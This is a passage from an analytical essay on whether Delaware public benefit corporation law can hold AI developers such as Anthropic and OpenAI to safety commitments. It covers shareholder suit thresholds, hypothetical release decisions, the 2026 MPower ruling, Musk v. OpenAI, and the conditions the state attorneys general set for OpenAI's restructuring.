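The board thus chooses the standards and judges whether the company has met them. An AI developer could measure its progress by the number of safety papers it published and leave out how often its models helped with cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not know how to measure public benefit or even ask the right questions about it. An outside standard would help, but section 366 makes one optional. A developer may also release several generations of models between statements.

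The company does not have to publish the statement, so at an unlisted developer only a few investors and employees may see it. At a listed developer, anyone can receive it by buying a share, and securities law also requires wider disclosure. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. But an ordinary listed corporation such as Alphabet has much the same incentive.

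### Who can sue, in numbers

A single share is enough to bring a derivative suit in an ordinary Delaware corporation, but Section 367 lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% and shares worth $2 million. The 2013 version applied this threshold only to derivative suits, but since 2020 it has covered all suits to enforce the duty.

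The $2 million alternative greatly lowers the threshold for a company as large as Anthropic. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, so 2% of the company would be about $35 billion. At the offer price of $83, $2 million of stock was about 24,100 shares, or roughly a millionth of the company. The number of shares needed falls as the price rises, and it was about 20,600 at the first day's closing price, 17% above the offer. A few hundred small investors could reach the threshold by pooling their holdings, and any sizable pension fund could reach it alone.

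An unlisted PBC of the same value would have no such alternative, and a plaintiff would need to hold the full $35 billion in shares. OpenAI will be in this position until it lists. Variant puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at around $130 billion. If that is 26% of the company, OpenAI is worth about $500 billion, and a 2% stake is worth about $10 billion. Only the Foundation, Microsoft and a few other very large investors could hold that much, and the Foundation has no need to sue a board it can replace. Going public would give thousands of other investors the right to sue.

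Senator Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would require plaintiffs to hold 2% of a company's stock, with no dollar alternative for listed companies. At Anthropic's value, that is 17,500 times as much stock as Delaware law requires. Anthropic's shareholders could still sue under section 367, because the company would have both a state and a federal charter. But if a company had only the federal duty, as Alphabet might, its shareholders would need the 2%. If Congress wants shareholders to enforce the duty at the largest developers, it could easily improve the bill by copying Delaware's dollar threshold.

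The low threshold applies only to the balancing duty, so an investor with $2 million in shares can sue over how Anthropic's board weighs safety, but not to protect the trust that helps choose the board. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside investors can enforce the agreement governing the trust only if they hold at least 10% of the voting power in a defined group of shares, continuously for a year before suing and then throughout the lawsuit. The trustees, the company and the holder of the founders' special share can enforce it separately.

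It is less certain who could enforce the law at a subsidiary. If a mandate let Alphabet convert only Google DeepMind, Alphabet might not be the only one able to sue. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo think a parent's shareholders might be able to bring a "double derivative" suit, which asserts a claim that belongs to the parent's subsidiary, but they warn that Delaware's test for such suits may make this largely impracticable.

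Many investors in a listed developer would hold enough shares to bring a case, but they would find it very hard to win.

### A suit over a hurried release

Suppose a listed Delaware PBC has a charter that commits it to developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Its safety team finds that a new model can break into well-defended company networks, and asks for two more months to build safeguards. A rival has just announced a launch. The directors discuss the request for an hour and approve a release that week. A pension fund with $8 million of the company's shares believes the directors gave the public's interest no real weight.

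The fund's lawyers would probably first demand the board's minutes and papers, which Delaware law allows shareholders to inspect for a proper purpose. They would then sue in the Court of Chancery, where a judge decides business disputes without a jury. The fund's $8 million holding would easily meet the threshold in section 367.

If the suit is derivative, the fund must usually ask the board to sue first, unless it can show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly. Plaintiffs often do this by showing that those directors would probably have to pay damages themselves. But an exculpation clause, combined with section 365, removes most of that risk, so the directors look impartial enough to decide whether the company should sue them, and many cases would end at this stage. The fund could argue instead that the board's failure to balance wronged shareholders directly,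 which would not require asking the board first. Section 367 mentions individual suits, but no court has yet decided when a failure to balance would support one.

If the case continues, the fund could make either of two kinds of claim that Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe. It could allege that the directors had stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or were pursuing it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. Or it could accept that the directors pursued all three but allege that they made a trade-off no rational person would make.

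Neither would be easy to prove. Minutes recording a discussion of the safety team's findings would be good evidence that the board did not disregard the public's interests. If the company limited who could use the model, or monitored it for misuse, a rational person might well have accepted the remaining risk. The charter would do little to help the fund, because both sides could claim to be acting responsibly for humanity's benefit.

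The fund would do better to argue that the decision did not meet the conditions of the safe harbor. If management had hidden the test results, or the directors had never asked for them, the decision might not count as informed. Even then, Delaware courts generally require gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary mistake. A director's personal conflict would also help the fund's case, for instance if the director owned a firm that would earn a large fee from the launch.

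The fund may have no board decision to challenge. Section 365 places the balancing duty on the board, but executives often decide on releases. Sharma reports that at Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks. In other cases, the fund would have to claim that the directors supervised the executives badly, and Yosifon thinks this is the kind of claim against which the law protects a PBC's board most.

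If the fund won, it would probably get an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. The judge could declare that the board had breached its duty, suspend access to the model, and order the directors to review the test results and decide again. The judge would be very unlikely to dictate how much testing was enough. The board could lawfully approve the same release after a longer and better-documented meeting.

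Timing would further reduce the value of such an order. To stop the release before a trial, the fund would have to persuade the judge that it was likely to win, that waiting for the trial would cause irreparable harm, and that this harm outweighed the harm from delaying the release. The fund might not hear of the decision to release the model until the model was public. A court could order a company to switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if the company had let people download the model, no order could bring back the copies.

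Damages would be realistic only if the directors had a conflict of interest, and would compensate the company only for its own losses. If the hurried release had earned a lot of money, the company might have no losses to recover, however much harm outsiders had suffered. The limited prospect of damages also makes a suit less likely, because shareholders' lawyers often work for a share of what they win. They can sometimes earn a fee for obtaining a court order, but this is less attractive.

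The threat of a suit could still do some good. Yosifon observes that in ordinary corporations even a weak suit takes up directors' time and brings bad publicity. A board that expects investors to read its minutes has a reason to ask for the safety team's findings, spend more than an hour on them and write down why it went ahead. Better preparation might sometimes change a decision. The benefit is modest, though, and ordinary corporations already provide some of it because their directors must also inform themselves.

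### How the model statute differs

Many other states based their benefit corporation laws on the model statute drafted for B Lab. Like Warren's bill, it requires every company it covers to pursue a general public benefit and makes a more specific purpose optional. The model statute requires directors to consider a list of affected groups, while Delaware law requires them to balance interests. Boards make the final decision under both laws, as Yosifon finds, even though "balance" sounds more demanding than "consider."

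The differences in disclosure are more important. The model statute requires a company to publish an annual report assessing itself against an independent body's standard, but does not require an audit. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) explains that Delaware's terms are less onerous, with outside evaluation and the appointment of a director or officer with special responsibility for the public benefit both optional. The model statute also makes the status harder to abandon by requiring a two-thirds vote.

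The model statute compares less favorably on lawsuits. Its current version generally requires shareholders to own 2% of a class of shares to sue, with no $2 million alternative, and it bars damages for failing to produce a public benefit. At a developer of Anthropic's size, the 2% threshold would exclude nearly every investor who could sue under Delaware law. But the model statute also lets any individual director sue, which Delaware's PBC law does not. A director elected by Anthropic's trust and outvoted by colleagues on a release would know far more about the decision than a pension fund and could act much sooner. A mandate could combine directors' right to sue with Delaware's low threshold and the model statute's public reports.

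### The case for leaving the decision to directors

There is a serious argument for judicial deference. A judge who reviewed a release closely would have to estimate the chance that a new model enables a disaster, compare it with the benefits the model might bring, and decide how much profit shareholders should give up to reduce that chance. Experts disagree about all of these. The judge would also usually be working after the event, when whether the release looked prudent or obviously dangerous would depend on how it had turned out.

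Yosifon adds that people disagree about what benefits society, and that the form exists to let different boards act on different answers. Someone has to choose, for example, between cheaper energy now and less pollution later, and a board can at least choose quickly and take responsibility for the whole company. If courts imposed a single view of the public good, companies would lose the freedom to experiment that makes the form valuable.

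Only shareholders can sue, which gives people who care mainly about safety another reason to support deference. Section 365 also protects shareholders' financial interests, so an investor could claim that a board that delayed a model for six months had stopped pursuing returns. More investors would probably object to losing money than to a hurried release. If judges looked closely at every balancing decision, cautious boards might end up in court more often than reckless ones. Deference would defeat the pension fund's claim, but it also protects a board that decides to wait.

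This is a good argument against asking judges to decide how safe a model should be, but it is awkward for supporters of a mandate because it leaves the public relying on the directors' judgment. Yosifon warns against assuming that this judgment will be gentle. He imagines an AI developer with an environmental purpose whose board accepts calamitous local damage from power generation because it believes faster AI will help the environment more in the end. He writes that such a board would have even less to fear from objectors under a PBC charter than an ordinary corporation's board would. He does not count this as a defect, because he values bold and varied experiments. His enthusiasm is harder to share when a technology's accidents could hurt millions of people who never agreed to the experiment.

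Courts regularly decide whether a company has broken a specific rule, which gives judges an option between weighing every interest themselves and deferring to the board on everything. Variant suggests that a developer's charter could promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation. A shareholder would then need to prove only that the company had skipped the evaluation. The directors could not defend themselves by saying they had balanced other interests, because the business judgment rule does not permit a board to violate the company's charter.

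A rule like this would be hard to keep current, because AI evaluations go out of date quickly and changing a charter takes a shareholder vote. The charter could instead require whatever evaluation an independent body currently prescribes, but then whoever ran that body would make the important decisions. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo advise keeping the purpose broad instead, which is good advice for a company that wants to avoid amendments. For the same reason, a developer left to write its own public benefit will seldom choose one specific enough for a court to enforce.

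## Which board decisions the duty could change

Supporters of a mandate usually hope to compel directors to hold their company back for the public's sake, but the PBC form mostly just permits them to. Directors must take the public into account, but the statutory safe harbor protects almost any informed decision they make. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation on how corporate law already governs AI, similarly says of OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures that form "widens the freedom to choose" but "never guarantees the choice."

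Permission to consider outsiders' interests matters only to directors who would otherwise lack it. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that scholars see the public benefit corporation form as nearly redundant, because the business judgment rule already protects most directors of ordinary corporations who consider those interests. A numerical example helps identify the decisions that the form could still change.

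### A three-month delay

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has finished a model, and its safety team estimates a 4% chance that criminals will use it for a cyberattack that does $50 billion of damage to other people. Three more months of work would remove the risk, so waiting is worth 4% of $50 billion, or $2 billion, to outsiders. Waiting would cost the company $500 million in profit, because some customers would sign with a rival.

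Waiting would also protect the company's reputation, since customers would leave if they learned that its model had made the attack possible. If an attack would cost the company more than $12.5 billion in lost business, 4% of that loss is more than $500 million, so shareholders gain from the delay. Waiting therefore benefits shareholders only if the company expects an attack to harm it more than a quarter as much as it harms everyone else.

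| Company's loss if the attack happens | Expected saving from waiting | Net effect of waiting on shareholders | May an ordinary board wait? | May a PBC's board wait? | Must either board wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $800 million | Gain of $300 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uncertain, $5 billion to $20 billion | $200 million to $800 million | Between a $300 million loss and a $300 million gain | Yes | Yes | No |
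| $2.5 billion | $100 million | Loss of $400 million | Not if it admits that it is waiting only for outsiders' sake | Yes | No |

If releasing the model would lose the company $20 billion, a board that cared only about profit would wait anyway. But a court would not order the board to wait. Directors who released the model would need only a rational reason, such as doubts about the safety team's estimate.

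Usually nobody knows what an accident would cost the company. If the estimates run from $5 billion to $20 billion, an ordinary board can delay the release on the grounds that customers' trust will be worth more in the long run. It can also choose to release, and a court would accept either decision. A PBC's board has the same two options.

The PBC form changes the legal answer when the company would clearly lose little, perhaps because investigators could never prove which model the criminals had used. Suppose the loss would be $2.5 billion. An ordinary board that recorded this figure and waited anyway, purely to protect strangers, would knowingly give up $400 million of its shareholders' money and make much the same admission as craigslist's directors. A PBC's board that recorded the same figure could lawfully either wait or release the model immediately.

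Even this difference depends on how candid the directors are. Reputational damage is hard to estimate, and an ordinary board that wants to wait can often find a credible estimate above $12.5 billion.

The PBC form is more likely to matter for the very worst risks, because shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose that releasing a model gives a company worth $1 trillion a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm to outsiders is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is at most $100 million. A board that counted only shareholders' money would release the model rather than accept a delay costing $500 million. A PBC's board may count the whole $10 billion.

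The balancing duty requires directors to consider the people a release would affect. To do that properly, they need an estimate like the $2 billion figure, whereas an ordinary board might see only the lost profit and a guess about the effect on the company's reputation. Some directors would find the larger number hard to ignore. But the statute does not specify how to calculate it, and the executives who want to launch the model may well prepare the board's papers.

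### A safety budget

The same reasoning applies to safety spending. Suppose a research team asks for another $300 million a year (again an invented figure). If banks refuse to buy the model without the extra work, the spending pays for itself. If the work might someday prevent an accident or help the company recruit, any board can defend it as a long-term investment.

If a safety team requests funding to build safety tools and give them to rivals, the spending plainly costs shareholders money, but an ordinary board could probably justify it as a way to earn goodwill. The public benefit corporation (PBC) form therefore adds even less to this decision than to a release decision. It also sets no minimum for safety spending, so a PBC's directors can consider the request carefully and still refuse it.

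Budgets are also harder to monitor than releases, because executives can move researchers from safety to product work midyear without asking the board, and no public event marks the change.

### Selling the company

Directors of an ordinary corporation can defend most kinds of restraint as good for shareholders in the long run. They cannot make that argument when the company is sold for cash, because the shareholders give up their shares and have no stake in its future. An ordinary board must then seek the best price, under a rule from a 1986 case involving the cosmetics company Revlon. This makes a cash sale the clearest case in which a PBC's duty differs.

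Stavros Gadinis used Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter to show Ortutay how the duty could change a board's decision. Suppose Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, but he had offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth. Gadinis says that refusing would have breached their duties. This may be slightly too strong, since a Delaware board that has not decided to sell can often reject a bid it honestly considers too low. But given their advisers' valuation, the directors in his example could not honestly have considered this bid too low. If Twitter had been a PBC, they could have weighed Musk's fitness to run it against the money.

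An AI developer might face a similar choice between a careless buyer offering $500 billion in cash and a careful one offering $450 billion. The directors of an ordinary corporation would have to favor the careless buyer. A PBC's directors could recommend the careful one, although shareholders would normally have to approve the sale and might refuse to give up $50 billion. The PBC's directors could also weigh the buyers' carefulness against the price and still recommend the higher bid.

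The power to refuse a buyer could matter even at a company that never receives a bid. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws on work by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who imagine a bidder that plans to raise a clean company's profits by making it dirty. Many shareholders may dislike the plan, but each holds too few votes to affect the outcome, so they do not feel responsible for it and they sell. Directors who foresee this adopt the dirty strategy themselves to keep the bidder away. Hart and Zingales call this gradual loss of social purpose "amoral drift". A board that could lawfully turn the bidder down would have less reason to adopt the dirty strategy before a bid arrives.

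However, few frontier developers are vulnerable to such a bidder. Nobody can take over OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceX against the wishes of the people who control most of the votes. At those companies, the duty would matter mainly if those people wanted to sell.

### Elections, investors and rivals

Critics of the PBC form think other pressures determine most of these decisions before the law becomes relevant. If a PBC's board gives up $400 million to protect strangers, shareholders can normally replace the directors at the next election without showing that they acted unlawfully.

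A company can give some of the votes to a trust or a nonprofit, but the PBC form does not require this, and it may not give the trust or nonprofit control over the board's decisions. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trust cannot make the company's everyday decisions. Trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

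The need for capital gives investors a second source of power. Tallarita, writing soon after Musk sued OpenAI in early 2024, argues that AI companies need so much money that investors can ask for control rights in return, and usually get them. A legal duty would not stop an investor from refusing to invest in the next funding round.

Rivals can change what a conscientious board ought to do. Sarah Kreps of Cornell wondered, in her interview with Ortutay, whether Anthropic and OpenAI would rethink their guardrails as competition grew from open Chinese models that are likely to answer anything. In the invented example, suppose a competitor is about to launch a similar model with weaker safeguards. Customers would leave faster, so waiting might cost $1.5 billion instead of $500 million. Waiting would also protect fewer people, because most criminals would use the competitor's model, and the benefit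 to outsiders might fall from $2 billion to $400 million. A PBC's board that weighed these figures honestly could decide to release, so the duty gives directors no special protection from a race.

### Staff who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees and suppliers who hold shares in an AI developer threaten its social mission more than the ordinary shareholders who worried Hart and Zingales. These "superstakeholders" profit when the company grows, as other investors do, but they also supply skills or computing power that it cannot do without.

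Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to quit, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

The employees had a lot of money at stake because outside investors had been about to buy some of their shares. After the firing, some investors began to withdraw and considered valuing the shares at zero. A sale completed in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft had a different kind of leverage because OpenAI relied on its servers. Altman had once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to them.

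The chapter acknowledges that its account of people's motives is speculation. Employees may also have been loyal to Altman, or angry about how the board had treated him. Whatever their motives, the episode is a problem for supporters of a mandate. The nonprofit's directors had no shareholders and no duty to increase profits, so they had more legal freedom to put the mission first than a PBC's directors have, yet they still could not keep their decision in place. The chapter concludes that PBC status would probably not have prevented the drift.

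One remedy it considers is to tie employees' shares to safety. Staff would receive more shares after, say, three years if the company met its safety goals, and fewer if it had accidents. Unlike the balancing duty, this would change what staff stood to gain from a hurried release. However, whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. Companies that tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals tend to choose goals the executives nearly always meet. Some harms might also take much longer than three years to appear, and few recruits would accept a much longer wait.

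### Who has a reason to enforce the duty

Even a board free of all these pressures could lose interest in its mission, and Tallarita asks who would then hold it to its promise. A founder or donor could write a contract prohibiting particular transactions, such as licensing the technology to for-profit companies or giving executives stock options. But no contract can specify the next director's character, when to fire the chief executive, or how to balance business and social needs in unforeseen situations. The board has to keep discretion over those things, so a great deal depends on who sits on it.

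Tallarita therefore wants developers to give outsiders the information, legal power and strong incentive to enforce the mission. He doubts good intentions will be enough, and borrows James Madison's idea that one person's ambition should check another's. He concedes that designing such a system for AI safety may be impossible.

Delaware's PBC law lets only shareholders sue to enforce the duty, and they have no financial reason to sue over a release when a delay would have cost them $400 million. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes a similar problem with Anthropic's trust, where shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the company but would be unlikely to sue lax trustees who let it pursue unsafe, profitable strategies.

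This problem is smaller if the PBC is listed. A foundation or wealthy individual who cared about AI safety could buy $2 million of Anthropic's stock to gain the right to sue. They would have the motive that ordinary investors lack, but would still have to overcome the courts' deference to the board.

### Legal cover under pressure

Supporters can reply that legal cover is most valuable when investors press hardest. When restraint costs the company little, an ordinary board can choose it without help from its charter. Investors object only when restraint becomes expensive, and directors then need to be able to say that the law allows it. Kreps likewise told Ortutay that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

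Hart and Zingales give this reply some support by arguing that boards drift toward profit even when no bidder threatens them, because directors believe they have a legal duty to maximize shareholders' returns. If that belief is mistaken or exaggerated, a charter that expressly says otherwise could correct it. The charter would also make it harder for directors to use the law as an excuse for what they wanted to do anyway. Michael Dorff thinks the public benefit form can reinforce a company culture that was already sincere.

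The investors who press hardest rarely depend on a lawsuit. They can withhold money or vote against directors, and the charter prevents neither. Legal cover should therefore help most at a company with secure directors and plenty of cash, but whose lawyers keep advising caution about shareholders' rights. Alphabet and Microsoft fit this description better than a startup does, because they earn large profits from other businesses. A mandate would convert both, so the argument for one is stronger than OpenAI's experience might suggest, though it still depends on directors wanting to wait.

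A rule aimed at the release itself would not require that. One example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is still a bill. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on July 23. On November 19, one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the July text, a provisional order could suspend a model over an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days, and a final order could suspend it for another 90, enough to cover the three-month delay in the example. The directors could not override the order by balancing other interests against it. If the company ignored the order for 90 days, it could be fined $900 million, well above the $500 million it would gain from releasing at once. Anyone who willfully violated the order could go to prison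 for up to ten years. The Secretary of Commerce would still have to learn of the danger in time, and might decide that a 4% chance of an attack was not an imminent risk.

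## What courts and attorneys general have done so far

No court appears to have held a company to its stated public benefit. Variant, an investor, says this in an article for startup founders, and the record in Delaware supports it. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) reports that Delaware courts gave no direct guidance on public benefit corporations until July 29, 2026, 13 years after the state created the form. The evidence for other states is weaker because it comes mainly from Variant, which is not a legal researcher.

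Shareholders do not seem to have tested the balancing duty either. Variant, citing a 2024 article by the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, counts four publicly traded Delaware PBCs whose shareholders have sued, none of them over balancing. There is no known ruling in a suit to enforce the duty, which section 367 allows only larger shareholders to bring, though a case that settled quickly could have gone unnoticed. No such suit against Anthropic had come to light by early December 2026, when its shares had been trading for only about two weeks.

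The lack of suits might mean that boards have balanced well, but the poor odds and small rewards of suing are a simpler explanation.

### The first ruling on PBC directors' duties

Investors who wanted a better price brought the July 2026 case. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had debt terms that required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025. Two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, which already held about $109 million of its debt, offered new money on harsh terms. The final deal let them exchange that debt for shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's last funding round, in 2021. Their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%.

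Three directors with no personal stake in the deal hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for alternatives, and approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a shareholder vote, but none was held. Investors with nearly 30% of the shares then sued the three directors for breach of duty, and the two lenders for helping them.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026). He held that the Revlon rule, under which a board selling control of a company must seek the best price, cannot bind a PBC's directors, because the statute requires them to balance price against other interests. He left open whether courts should still review a sale of control in a PBC more strictly than usual, by asking whether the directors' balancing was reasonable.

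This is the best court result so far for supporters of the PBC form. A PBC board that prefers a careful buyer to a higher bidder can now cite a judicial opinion as well as the statute. But the opinion is a trial court's, and the Delaware Supreme Court could disagree.

The rest of the opinion is less encouraging for anyone hoping to enforce a PBC's mission. Cook applied section 365's safe harbor, which protects informed, disinterested decisions that a person of sound judgment might approve. The investors had conceded that the directors were disinterested. Cook wrote that to show the directors were uninformed, the investors needed to allege facts about all three interests that a PBC's board must balance, but their complaint discussed only the search for a better price. They later argued that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, but they had never used their right to inspect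 the company's records to find out.

Cook then equated the "sound judgment" condition with waste, an old legal claim that almost never succeeds. A company wastes its assets only if it gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, and MPower had received a loan it badly needed.

Under that test, the pension fund in the earlier example could hardly challenge a hurried release as irrational, because a dangerous model that earns money is not a waste of the company's assets. The fund's better argument, that the directors had not informed themselves, is now uncertain. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads the opinion as requiring facts about all three interests. On a strict reading, the claim might fail if the board had studied the revenue forecasts closely but never opened the safety team's report. That would make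 little sense, and a later judge could well decide that ignoring one interest is enough. Cook did not need to settle the point because these investors had complained only about price.

The ruling also protected the two lenders. Directors who meet the safe harbor's conditions have by definition fulfilled their duties, so nobody can be liable for helping them breach those duties. A large investor who pressed an AI developer's board for an early launch could therefore share the directors' protection.

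PBC status may not have changed the outcome in the MPower case, because Cook said he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim against the directors anyway, under the company's exculpation clause and a separate safe harbor that also covers ordinary corporations. He also did not say what a proper balance looks like.

Based on the case, the law firm Akerman recommends that a PBC's minutes record how the board considered shareholders, other affected people and the public benefit. Writing this down might help an AI developer's board think more carefully about a release, or it might become a formality, with lawyers drafting the text before the meeting.

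### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI drew far more attention than the MPower case but had less to do with the PBC form. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and accused Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He filed the federal case in August 2024, more than a year before OpenAI's operating company became a PBC.

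The claims that went to trial in spring 2026 were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk argued that the defendants had misused a charity's assets and profited from doing so. Neither claim concerned the duty of a PBC's directors to balance interests. Musk asked the court to reverse the conversion into a PBC, as the Grunin Center reports, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts. The defendants might also have had to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026).

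The jurors heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), and found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed the claims as untimely. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

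So nobody decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether Musk could have enforced that mission if he had sued sooner. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, argued that his donations came with no conditions and created no charitable trust for him to enforce. If she was right, a donor who sued promptly would lose too.

The case tests the PBC form only indirectly, by showing that a deadline for suing works badly when a company changes gradually. OpenAI set up its first profit-making arm in 2019 and completed its conversion in 2025. A plaintiff who sues at the first sign of change may have little proof of harm, but waiting for proof may mean missing the deadline. A dispute about a single model release would not raise this difficulty, because everyone would know the release date.

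### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general have changed OpenAI's structure far more than any court has. In December 2024 the company proposed a structure in which a PBC would run the business and a separate nonprofit would lose control of it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. After they pressed the company, it agreed in 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge.

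The Delaware and California attorneys general agreed not to object to OpenAI's conversion, on conditions set out in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The most important condition replaces the balancing duty in decisions about safety and security. On those issues, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns or any other interest. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, an ordinary PBC's board could weigh $500 million of lost profit against $2 billion of expected harm to outsiders, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the lost profit. They could still release the model at once if they believed that, for example, its medical uses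 would do humanity more good than a delay.

A second condition gives the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee the right to approve the PBC's actions on safety and security. A contract between the two organizations must guarantee this right. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC but may attend all PBC board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

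The nonprofit also has the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and can remove them. It must approve any change to the PBC's mission, any sale of the company and, with some exceptions, any new class of shares that could vote on directors. Under the PBC's charter, holders of two-thirds of the shares can also remove directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

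| Question | Delaware's usual rules for a PBC | OpenAI under the 2025 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| May directors consider profit in safety decisions? | Yes, as one of the interests they balance | No |
| Who can halt a release? | The board and the executives it authorizes | The nonprofit's safety committee as well |
| Who appoints directors? | Shareholders | The nonprofit |
| Who receives progress reports? | Shareholders, at least every two years | The public, at least every year |
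| Who can enforce the commitments? | Shareholders with a minimum holding | The attorneys general as well |

The California Attorney General also obtained regular access to the company. Senior staff of the PBC must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a new mission. The office can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute about the agreement.

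The duty to report to the public is weaker than it looks. The Grunin Center notes that the agreements do not specify what OpenAI must measure, how it should choose its measures or what outside benchmark it must use. OpenAI's public reports could therefore be as flattering as an ordinary PBC's reports to its shareholders, although OpenAI must report every year and an ordinary PBC may report every two years.

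### Where the attorneys general got their power

The attorneys general got their leverage from the law of charitable assets. A nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its directors, so the state's attorney general represents the people the nonprofit is supposed to serve. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice identifies those people as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state even when the nonprofit holding them comes from elsewhere. Latsonas recounts that when OpenAI wanted to reorganize a business its nonprofit controlled, the attorneys general raised the possibility of blocking the reorganization.

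Pennsylvania's attorney general used the same power in an older case. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls Hershey, the chocolate company, tried to sell it. Variant notes that no shareholder vote stood in the way, but the attorney general sued to stop the sale.

OpenAI's abandoned plan would have made it a PBC with no nonprofit in control. It would have had the same legal form as a PBC that a nonprofit controls, and perhaps even the same mission. But Not For Private Gain concludes that the attorneys general could not have overseen it through charity law, and that only shareholders could have acted if it had grossly disregarded that mission.

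Most frontier developers have no nonprofit parent, and a PBC mandate would not make their assets charitable. Anthropic has been a PBC from the start and has no such parent, and neither do Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX. If legislators wanted attorneys general to police these companies' public duties as they police charitable assets, the mandate would have to grant that power expressly.

California's terminology can hide this difference. The agreement with OpenAI refers to the attorney general's responsibility for assets held by "public benefit corporations", but in California law that term means a type of nonprofit. Latsonas writes that attorneys general oversee nonprofits and public benefit corporations generally, and the Grunin Center expects them to become central to the governance of AI companies that are PBCs. Both are right about OpenAI, but it is much less clear what attorneys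 general could demand of Anthropic.

Even at OpenAI, oversight depends heavily on who is attorney general. Jennings has said that her staff are "not shy to go into the courtroom", but she and Bonta are elected, and their successors may have other priorities. The Grunin Center adds that attorneys general have limited capacity, and that OpenAI's size and fame probably explain much of the attention it received. This matters less for a mandate covering only half a dozen famous companies than for benefit corporations in general.

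### Whether OpenAI's conditions will work

Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring, so its fairly favorable verdict carries some weight. In a statement signed by three lawyers and advocates and a former OpenAI employee, the group calls the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the first plan. It particularly values the nonprofit's power to stop a release and the rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions. It also thinks the attorneys general may watch OpenAI more closely now that they have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask questions.

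Its main concern is that the nonprofit and the PBC share most of their directors. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, and after a year the conditions require only two who do not. A director who approves a launch at a PBC meeting would have to judge it afresh on behalf of the nonprofit. The attorneys general required annual training on these separate duties, which seems a modest remedy.

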